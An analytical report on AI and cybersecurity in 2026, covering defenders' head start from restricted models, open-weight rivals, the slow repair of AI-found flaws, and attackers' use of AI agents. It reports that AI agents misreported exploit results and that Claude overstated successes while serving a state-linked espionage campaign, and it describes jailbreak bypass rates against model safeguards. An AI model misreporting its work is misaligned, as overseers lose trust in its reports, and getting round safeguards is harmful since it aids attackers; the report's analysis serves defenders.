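An attacker can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. In practice, attempts at the same request are not independent, and each one gives the developer another chance to notice. OpenAI also monitors for misuse across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The 8.5% figure appears to measure only the model's own refusals, so attacks may succeed less often against the whole system. They could also succeed more often if they use methods missing from OpenAI's collection.

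Refusal rates depend heavily on what testers ask for. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when the testers used publicly known ways around its safeguards. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. Attackers have no reason to announce their intentions, so tests with openly malicious requests make a model look safer than it is.

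Other open-weight models' safeguards did little better. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks, and Irregular reported no refusals from GLM-5.3 in its scenarios. In Anthropic's tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, and the Claude models might not resist an expert. But the independent results also indicate that these open-weight models' safeguards would hardly slow an attacker down.

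Experts can get past even strong safeguards, as Amazon researchers did with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, but a developer can do this only for models it hosts. No one can add a classifier to every downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

Safeguards probably extend defenders' head start considerably against ordinary criminals, but much less against skilled and patient groups. Fable 5 first went on sale in June, about eleven weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. If its safeguards stopped most attackers, they preserved those eleven of the 20 weeks between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3; otherwise, the head start ended when Fable 5 went on sale.

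### What more competitors do to the head start

Defenders' head start over a given group of attackers ends when those attackers can use any equally good model. Its length therefore depends on the fastest developer whose models they can get, and each new competitor could shorten it.

Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other developers would have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Suppose that each of *n* rivals is equally likely to reach that level at any time in that period, independently of the others. The first then does so after 6 + 6/(*n* + 1) months on average, so each extra rival shortens the head start by less than the one before. The average is nine months with one rival, eight with two, and seven with five.

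In Anthropic's ExploitBench trials, GLM-5.3 reached the predicted capability only about 12 weeks after the prediction, well before the forecast period began. This does not refute the forecast, which was about many developers, but a single developer is enough to end defenders' head start if it publishes its model's weights.

Attackers who wait a few months for an open-weight model to catch up may also get a capability far more cheaply than the defenders who had it first. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. These are advertised prices, and running a downloaded model may cost more or less.

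Competition has also affected how cautious developers are. Axios reported in August that Chinese developers were pressing ahead with security training while some American developers slowed their releases. When only the leaders slow down, defenders have a smaller lead at any given moment, but the other developers still match an existing model such as Mythos Preview on the same date.

Z.ai also imitated the American developers by reserving GLM-5.3's most sensitive security functions for verified users and promising to widen access through "a consistent and responsible process", much as Anthropic had done in Project Glasswing (Baptista and Chen). One observer quoted in their report knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The delay lasted only two weeks, which is too short to fix many vulnerabilities. A few other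 Chinese developers have since gone further by withholding weights or weakening their models' attack skills.

Defenders can get a new head start with each stronger model. If the gap stays at AISI's figure of four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as Astra should appear between January and April 2027. The gap was longer in 2025, so defenders who plan around last year's figure may have less time than they expect.

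### Was there ever a head start?

Critics of Project Glasswing can cite the curl result and AISLE's claim about small open models as evidence that older or smaller models could already find many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview. If attackers could have found those flaws anyway, keeping the model from them achieved little.

Cheng and colleagues replied in May that Anthropic had always worried less about Mythos Preview finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into the parts of an exploit and combine those parts into a complete attack. They called this ability one of the main reasons for the restricted release. Anthropic had an interest in defending its decision, but independent tests also showed that the skill was scarce. In June, CAISI measured an ExploitBench score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model available. That was well under half of Mythos Preview's score.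 In July, Kimi K3 still could not complete any exploits in the same test.

The reply is less convincing for attackers who already had human experts. An intelligence agency can use a cheap model to find flaws and have its own staff write the exploits. Mythos Preview would have saved the agency time, which matters if it wants to attack thousands of targets, but probably wouldn't have given it an entirely new ability. The head start therefore helped defenders most against criminals who could not write a browser exploit or afford to buy one.

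By September, those criminals had a much cheaper option. Kumari reports that Anthropic used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, to build a working exploit from two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. It took 20 minutes of an Anthropic researcher's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40. A beginner might have needed far longer.

Others argued that the head start was about to end. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June call to action from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that its members no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious actors. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports the alliance's warning that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. But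 a head start is meant to give defenders a few months. Uren's article appeared on June 26, about two months before GLM-5.3's weights were released, and defenders could still repair a good deal of software in that time.

### Comparison with a 90-day disclosure period

The 20 weeks between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights equal roughly one and a half of the usual 90-day disclosure periods. If a partner reported a flaw on April 7, the maintainer's 90 days ran out on July 6, seven weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. If a partner reported one in June, the maintainer could still have been within the deadline when the weights came out. The roughly 150 organizations that Anthropic invited on June 2 had at most about 12 weeks, slightly less than one disclosure period.

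AISI's gap of four to seven months would allow about 1.3 to 2.3 disclosure periods of 90 days, or at least four under Anthropic's new 30-day limit for serious flaws. A shorter limit allows more rounds of finding and reporting flaws, but it doesn't give maintainers more time to fix them.

The head start on a particular flaw can also end long before attackers have a better model, because a published patch shows them where the flaw is. After that, users who have not installed the patch are protected mainly by the difficulty of writing an exploit, and GLM-5.3 has made exploits easier to write.

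## From flaws found to fixes installed

A head start protects people only if defenders use it to repair software and get the repairs installed. AI models can now find flaws in hours, but people still do most of the work that follows. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts see repair as the bottleneck.

Anthropic's scan of open-source software shows where the work slows down, because Anthropic has published counts for most of the stages since May 2026.

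| Stage | Who does most of the work | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The AI model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked | Outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported | Anthropic and the firms | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | Maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Given a CVE number or advisory | Maintainers | 88 | 733 |
| Installed | Owners of the machines | No count | No count |

Not every flaw goes through every stage. Of the 5,087 reports in November, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. The November figure of 733 covers CVE numbers and advisories on GitHub, a site that hosts many open-source projects, whether or not a patch exists. Only some are public so far, and a flaw with both a number and an advisory counts twice.

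### Checking what the model found

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any separate crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone checks it. The figure of 37,966 candidates is therefore not a count of real flaws.

Checking a suspected flaw is slow because someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and find out whether a fix already exists. When Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser by the time staff had validated and submitted the first flaw.

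By November, the outside firms had checked about 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. In May, Anthropic reported that 90.6% of the 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical were real flaws, although only 62.4% kept a high or critical rating.

These rates may not hold for the unchecked candidates. According to Help Net Security, the security company Echo cautions that the firms probably did not receive a random sample. If Anthropic sent them the most promising candidates first, the rest will contain more mistakes. The rate also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

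Maintainers rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Of the flaws that both had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). A maintainer who works through reports in the order of Claude's ratings will therefore spend a lot of time on minor problems while more serious ones wait.

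Reports of confirmed flaws can also be delayed. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November but sent maintainers only 1,862 reports. Some of the others were repeats or already known, but Anthropic says many real flaws are still unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to handle them. Meanwhile, other people may find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, the company he works for, describes an OpenSSL flaw that the startup AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

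### What reaches the maintainers

A maintainer who receives a report has to decide whether it is correct and whether the problem matters, then write, test and release a fix. Many do this unpaid. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that one project had stopped paying for reports in order to discourage automated, low-quality ones, and that smaller projects feared they would be next.

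Better reports also take up maintainers' time, because they have to repair real flaws, while they can dismiss invalid reports quickly. According to a daily.dev summary of an InfoQ article, the Linux kernel's security mailing list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, at least a tenfold increase. The kernel's maintainers said that the reports were now mostly legitimate.

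Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of its reports by then, but the share had fallen to 71% by November. The drop fits Anthropic's explanation that maintainers are receiving more reports from everyone.

The curl project has had a particularly poor experience. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November 6. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor vulnerabilities, and nine still needed a decision, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). At most 15 of the 34 could therefore be real vulnerabilities.

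On October 26, curl stopped taking private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), reporters must now post these publicly because the project could not cope with the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. The change saves the maintainers from coordinating a secret repair for every small flaw, but it also lets attackers read about a flaw before a fix exists, which could do serious damage if the reporter has underrated it.

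Anthropic's own tests of its reports went much better. In October, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project and emails its findings to the maintainers without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report and 11 real but already known or duplicated, and rejected one.

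Part of the difference is probably that earlier AI tools had already found some of curl's flaws, leaving fewer to find. Different people also judged the findings, and a tester may confirm that a program misbehaves when the maintainer knows that no attacker could reach that part of it. The maintainer's judgment is more relevant here because it determines whether anyone writes a fix.

Not every maintainer finds the reports a burden. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit because engineers can verify them right away. OSS Scanner is meant for projects that have time to handle its reports. Projects must opt in, can pause the reports, and face no automatic 90-day deadline.

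Sending reports unchecked has also produced many duplicates. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 reports directly to maintainers who wanted them. In November, it lowered the number to 3,225, saying it had stopped counting the many reports that duplicated its other findings. Roughly a third of the unchecked reports were therefore probably duplicates, and each may have taken up a maintainer's time before anyone noticed.

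### How many flaws maintainers have repaired

By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-rated flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those patches with Claude and probably misses a few. Anthropic also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much to do.

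Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched, which are likely to be the easy ones. If the 455 unpatched flaws took three months each, the average for all 530 would be about eleven weeks.

In November, VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates in between. VulnCheck took this count from Anthropic's *ledger*, a public list with 7,349 entries. Most entries contain little more than a *hash*, a kind of digital fingerprint. When Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw, outsiders can use the hash to check that nobody has altered them.

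As Cornelißen points out, 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have released a fix for. Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's articles, had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in those two months, rather than the 15 added to the ledger. Anthropic is partly to blame for the confusion, because it publishes two very different numbers for what sounds like the same thing.

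The ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates, nearly eight times the number of fixes. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of its own findings. Flaws that somebody else had already reported are instead among the 419 entries marked "withdrawn", which also include other discarded entries. The duplicates are therefore weak evidence for VulnCheck's view that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but they do support VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers.

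VulnCheck found 442 CVE numbers credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those issued in 2026. This is evidence against the idea that one model now finds most of the world's flaws, but it is a poor measure of Project Glasswing as a whole, because a partner that quietly repairs a flaw it finds in its own software may never request a CVE number. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which Cornelißen thinks helps explain its sharp tone.

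Fixes also lag behind reports in Anthropic's larger count. Between May and November, maintainers received about 3,500 additional reports and released about 530 fixes, or one fix for every six or seven reports. At the pace of September and October, clearing the remaining reports would take more than three years, even if no new ones arrived. Some of those reports are mistaken or too minor to act on, so the backlog of needed fixes is smaller.

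The overall share of 12% understates maintainers' progress because many of the reports are recent. A fairer test counts only the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, more than five months before November. If all 629 fixes were for these older flaws, maintainers would have repaired 39% of them, or 49% if a fifth of the older reports were duplicates or mistakes. The real share is probably lower, since maintainers must have fixed some newer flaws too, although unannounced fixes could raise it. Even 49% is just under the half that defenders need in the earlier repair model, and not everyone will have installed the fixes.

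### Why companies repair their own code faster

Companies that search their own software do much better at patching flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its scanning product for companies, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. In the whole period up to November, open-source maintainers patched fewer than a third as many of the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

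Anthropic says this is because these companies are fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. A company can tell an employee to stop other work and write the repair. The employee knows how customers use the program and does not have to persuade a stranger that the flaw matters. If the software runs only on the company's own servers, as with many websites, the company can also install the repair itself.

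Firefox is open source, but its maker, Mozilla, has paid engineers. Mozilla asked for Anthropic's early findings in bulk, without each one being validated first. Anthropic sent 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws after that, so even a well-staffed project has to keep searching.

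Project Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scanning between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total have a high or critical rating so far. The partners' figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

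Outsiders cannot check the survey's figure of 129,000 the way they can check an entry in the ledger, and partners may differ in what they mean by "verified". Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, reported 2,000 bugs in May and rated 400 of them high or critical. Another company might have counted only the 400. The survey figure also doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners have repaired.

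Careful checking may also help volunteers fix flaws faster. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search called KIberschutz, which has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes this to cross-checking every finding and including a demonstration that the maintainer can repeat. He is promoting his own service, and may have chosen unusually responsive projects. But he sent an average of eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's seven and a half, so a lighter load does not seem to explain the difference.

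### OpenAI's Linux flaws

In October, OpenAI searched the Linux kernel with the model it later released as GPT-6 Cyber. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents first selected the 7% of the code that mattered most for security, then found 2,308 possible flaws in it within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these in another 30 hours. A third group wrote exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine through 948 flaws.

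The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per flaw. The researchers had to check the agents' work because agents sometimes misreport their results. In an earlier run, the agents reported 200 successes, but people found that 20 of those exploits used a different flaw from the assigned one. OpenAI's staff now review every exploit, patch and severity rating before they contact the kernel's maintainers.

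According to OpenAI figures reported by Help Net Security, the company's model wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws it found. After ten days, the official kernel contained fixes for 61 of the flaws, another 43 had patches waiting for release, and people were publicly discussing 299. These figures explain why news reports differ on how many flaws the maintainers have repaired. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* suggests in its headline that nearly all of them have patches, while Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* says that more than 100 do.

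That leaves 588 flaws that the maintainers had not patched and nobody was publicly discussing, or 545 if the 43 waiting patches are for flaws not already subtracted. These were the most valuable to defenders, provided no attacker had found them.

It is less clear who found the others first. Help Net Security presents the 61 fixes as a sign that the maintainers work quickly, while TechRadar treats them as flaws that were already known when OpenAI found them. OpenAI thanks the maintainers for their urgent work and other researchers for contributing findings, so both accounts are probably partly right. If other researchers had independently found most of the patched and discussed flaws, about four in ten of OpenAI's finds were rediscoveries. An overlap that large would help defenders, as it does in the earlier repair model.

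The maintainers could not have dealt with all 948 flaws at once. At five to ten reports a day, already far above the old rate, just receiving them would have taken three to six months. OpenAI followed the kernel community's suggestion to send the most serious ones first.

### Patches that AI models write

Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* quotes OpenAI as calling automatic repair "essential" for securing software fast enough. To fix the Linux flaws, OpenAI gave its model the relevant code and told it to follow the style of the code nearby, run automatic checks on the patch, and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

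Searching for similar flaws can save maintainers from handling each one separately. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI and Trail of Bits built a system that learns patterns from old flaws and searches other projects for the same patterns. It removes duplicates and likely false alarms before security engineers confirm the rest.

Google has connected CodeMender, its repair system, to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that has tested important open-source projects since 2016. According to tl;dr sec, maintainers can now get a proposed patch along with the report of a flaw. Anthropic's OSS Scanner also includes a patch when it has one, and maintainers can specify what kind they would find useful.

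A maintainer who receives a proposed patch doesn't have to write it but still has to review it. If a kernel maintainer needed one hour to review each of OpenAI's 948 patches, reviewing them all would take almost 24 weeks of full-time work. An hour may be too little, because a patch that looks correct can break something else, as many of the agents' repairs did in the contest run by Balassone and colleagues. A useful test of automatic repair would therefore measure how many patches maintainers accept without changes and how many cause problems later, whereas OpenAI's figure counts only proposals.

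Developers have not let models install patches without human approval. TNW (2026) reports that a person has to approve every patch in Claude Security. This seems sensible while the error rate is unknown. Automatic approval might first make sense for programs with thorough tests, where a mistake is likely to show up before anyone installs the update.

Money could pay for more reviewers. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies put $12.5 million into grants in March to help maintainers sort and repair the flaws. Split equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has sent reports, that would be about $18,000 each, enough for a few months of part-time help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million for open-source security, which TNW describes as credits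 for using Anthropic's models. Volunteers can use credits to produce more patches, but not to cover their living expenses.

Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* points out that Google and Anthropic both rely heavily on open-source code, so a repair in a volunteer's project may also protect the companies' own products.

### Getting the fix onto machines

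A released patch protects users only after it is installed. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show whether users have installed the patches. In October, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's. Attackers already use these flaws, so system owners have more reason to hurry with them than with most others.

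The delay uses up much of the head start. If a Glasswing partner found a flaw on April 7, the repair took two weeks, and installation took another three months, a typical machine would have been patched by about July 21, a month before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. For a flaw found on June 2, when Anthropic invited more partners, the same steps would have ended in mid-September, about three weeks after the release. This schedule leaves no time for checking or reporting, and two weeks is optimistic for a repair.

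Each stage also reduces the fix share. If maintainers repair 80% of the flaws that defenders find, and owners install the repairs on 60% of machines, defenders achieve only 48% of the possible protection. Better patch writing can raise the repair rate but does little to raise the installation rate.

More patches also mean more work for the people who install them. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expects its own patch numbers to keep growing. In Echo's survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders, 37% said detecting more vulnerabilities than they could fix was the biggest barrier to securing the software they depend on, and only 11% planned to invest next in finding more.

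Anthropic advises organizations to spend less time testing and installing patches. However, a bad update can do as much damage as an attack, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a week of testing lowers the chance that an update will shut down a hospital's computers from 2% to 0.5%, and that an intrusion would do ten times as much damage as a shutdown. The testing is worthwhile only if the chance of an intrusion during that week is below 0.15%. That chance rises as attackers write exploits faster, which gives the hospital more reason to install the update early. It can limit the damage from a bad update by trying it on a few machines first.

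OpenAI warns organizations that delay updates to assume that a capable attacker who gets into an ordinary user's account on an out-of-date system can take over the whole machine. It recommends isolating programs from one another so that one unpatched flaw does not expose everything. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second login step besides the password, and detailed activity records. An organization can set up these measures once and get some protection from flaws that it has not yet patched or that nobody has reported.

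### Why developers advertise flaws more than fixes

Anthropic announced more than 10,000 serious flaws after Project Glasswing's first month, and OpenAI announced 948 Linux exploits before maintainers had fixed most of the flaws. OpenAI estimated that the exploits would have earned between $18.9 million and $66.3 million at past hacking contests. TechRadar thought the report read like "guerilla marketing" for an unreleased model.

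Flaws are easier to count than fixes. A developer knows within days how many flaws its model has found, but the number fixed depends on other people and keeps changing for months. Installed fixes are even harder to count, because a maintainer usually cannot see who runs the software.

Difficulty in counting is only part of the explanation. Glasswing's partners know which of their own flaws they have repaired, so Anthropic could have asked for that number in the same survey that produced the 129,000. It may have asked and found that partners did not want to reveal how many flaws remained open. The number of discoveries is also better advertising because it is larger than the number of repairs.

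Developers sometimes compete on fixing flaws. Google promotes its Flash Cyber model by citing the number of correct patches it writes, and Anthropic publishes its count of patched flaws even though critics use that count against the company. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws.

Customers and journalists could ask each developer what share of its reported flaws maintainers had fixed within 90 days, counting only flaws the maintainers considered serious. A developer could raise that share by checking its reports more carefully, sending a good patch with each one, or paying for a maintainer's time. It could also raise the share by reporting only flaws that are easy to fix, so it would have to publish the number of serious flaws alongside the percentage.

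## What attackers have done with AI models

Unrepaired flaws do harm only when someone exploits them. Outsiders can observe the break-ins that victims report, the flaws that investigators have seen attackers use, and the time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack on it. These records omit intrusions that nobody noticed, and even when investigators find an intrusion, they often can't tell whether the attacker used an AI model.

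### How far to trust the figures

Counts of the flaws that attackers exploit differ by source. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, recorded 141 between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). VulnCheck identified nearly 500 in the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The US government's catalogue showed no increase by late July (The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026)). The three organisations probably track different products and require different evidence, so a change within one count is more informative than a comparison between two.

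Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the group's own research, activity it sees in Gemini, and break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. A small clinic is unlikely to hire Mandiant, so a break-in there may never appear in the data.

Identifying the use of AI is harder still. In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI (Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this. The evidence, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), was that the code contained overly explanatory comments, a made-up severity rating and patterns common in AI-written programs. An attacker can delete comments in seconds, so this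 method will miss careful attackers.

Developers also see only what happens on their own computers. Google disabled the accounts and other assets of a Chinese espionage group that was using Gemini to design an automated attack system. If the group had instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer could have noticed. The public record therefore probably understates attackers' use of open-weight models.

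John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's team, appears to make the claim in the title of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, whether an attacker used AI matters less than whether AI let them do something new, or attack faster or more often.

Most of these figures come from companies that sell defenses. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, a short post about the team's November findings, moves straight from the threat to Google's product for countering it. But commercial interest doesn't push every company toward alarm. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, which also sells security products, told reporters in July that the numbers did not support "the doom and gloom prophets".

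### How much of an attack AI now runs

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a few decisions per campaign. Claude also overstated its successes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

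The percentage of the work done by AI is hard to interpret, because choosing a target may take a person five minutes and matter more than hours of automated searching. Still, five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the campaign showed that a language model could do much of the routine work of espionage.

Mandiant investigated a faster case in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organization's cloud systems and used AI agents there to plan, build and run a mass theft of logins. The campaign took less than six hours and compromised thousands of logins belonging to third parties. But Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (September 2026).

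Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system that Google had found by November on a server its operator had left open to the internet. It used several AI models, some of them leading commercial ones and some running locally. When the makers of popular web applications announced patches, the system worked out what they had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google called this the first time it had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop". The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

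This change is real but narrower than the title of Google's post suggests. The system looked for n-days, which are much easier to find than zero-days, and it was labeled a pilot in its settings. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google has not disclosed the number of victims or established that one of the system's exploits led to the stolen data. OhmyNews, a Korean news site, reports that Google rates the current threat at a level where AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator still involved.

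Attackers are also using open-source tools that coordinate teams of AI agents, some of them made for penetration testers. The FBI warned on November 13 that attackers had used one of these, ARTEX, since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Google has confirmed that attackers have used two others, CAIRN and PentAGI, against live targets, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups are experimenting with such tools, which can exploit simple flaws and change tactics when an attempt fails.

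For now, these attacks are fairly easy to spot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that they leave recognizable traces in network traffic and code, because attackers have chosen speed over stealth. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra likewise made almost no progress at avoiding detection.

Google expects stealth to improve. According to the same article, it also expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, or between February and May 2027. OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026), a Spanish news article, instead gives one to three months for attacks with almost no human involvement.

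The cost of strong models and computing power is one of the main obstacles for attackers, according to Google, and some get around it by stealing access. In several cases Mandiant handled in 2026, intruders ran AI models on a victim's cloud account. The fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Criminals resell such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. The thief looks like an existing customer to the developer, so an identity check at sign-up doesn't help, although the model's other safeguards still apply.

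### More exploited flaws, and faster attacks

Google's counts rose in 2026, and most of the increase came from flaws that were already public. The first two rows below come from ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), and the third is their difference.

| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
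| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Others, mainly n-days | 2.5 | 7 |

The number of zero-days rose to 22 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). If the average for the eight months was 11, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, slightly more than in 2025. Google warns that a few campaigns or a vendor's release schedule can easily shift a monthly count, so August alone does not establish a trend.

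The year as a whole still looks unusual. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Even if attackers went back to 9.4 a month after August, the total for 2026 would be about 125, well above the 2023 record.

Exploitation of other flaws nearly tripled, from a low starting point. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public descriptions of flaws into exploits. Hultquist says in the Hindustan Times that attackers still mostly go after "known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale.

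Measurements of the time to exploitation also fell, but they differ widely. The security company Recorded Future puts the average at 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 hours in 2025. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days to 80, although the share of flaws that attackers exploited on the day of disclosure fell too. The companies must be measuring different sets of flaws or counting from different events. Both figures also exclude the great majority of flaws, which aren't known to have been exploited, so an average of 24 hours doesn't mean that attackers exploit a typical flaw within a day.

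Recent figures can also make attackers look faster than they are. A study of flaws disclosed in 2026 can't yet include those that attackers will first exploit in 2027, so it leaves out some of the slow cases. A fair comparison would track each year's flaws for the same length of time after disclosure.

Individual cases show how fast attacks can spread, which a count of exploited flaws does not measure. In late August, attackers combined two zero-day flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers. OhmyNews reports that Huntress, a security company, used a language model to build a working exploit within a day of the disclosure. Four days after disclosure, an attacker who probably used AI to write exploits and compile a target list hit hundreds of organizations. The attacker went from initial access to full control of a network within minutes.

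Attackers can also benefit from flaws that defenders find. An AI research agent built by the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups did so within seven days.

AI-generated exploits that don't work also waste defenders' time. Hundreds of them appeared online after the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released two patches on October 21. Security researchers had to check each exploit.

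### Why attackers use so few of the new flaws

Attackers exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed between January and August, according to Google. VulnCheck found in November that attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic's warnings about its model were exaggerated.

Whether two exploited flaws out of 442 is high or low depends on the comparison. At Google's rate, attackers would have exploited one, so Anthropic's flaws look more attractive than average. But VulnCheck counts far more exploited flaws than Google does. It identified nearly 500 in the first half of the year, and the US vulnerability database recorded 45,207 new flaws by July 27, which suggests a rate of about 1.1%. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about five of Anthropic's flaws. The chance of two or fewer would then be about one in eight,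 so the figure is only weak evidence that attackers find these flaws less useful.

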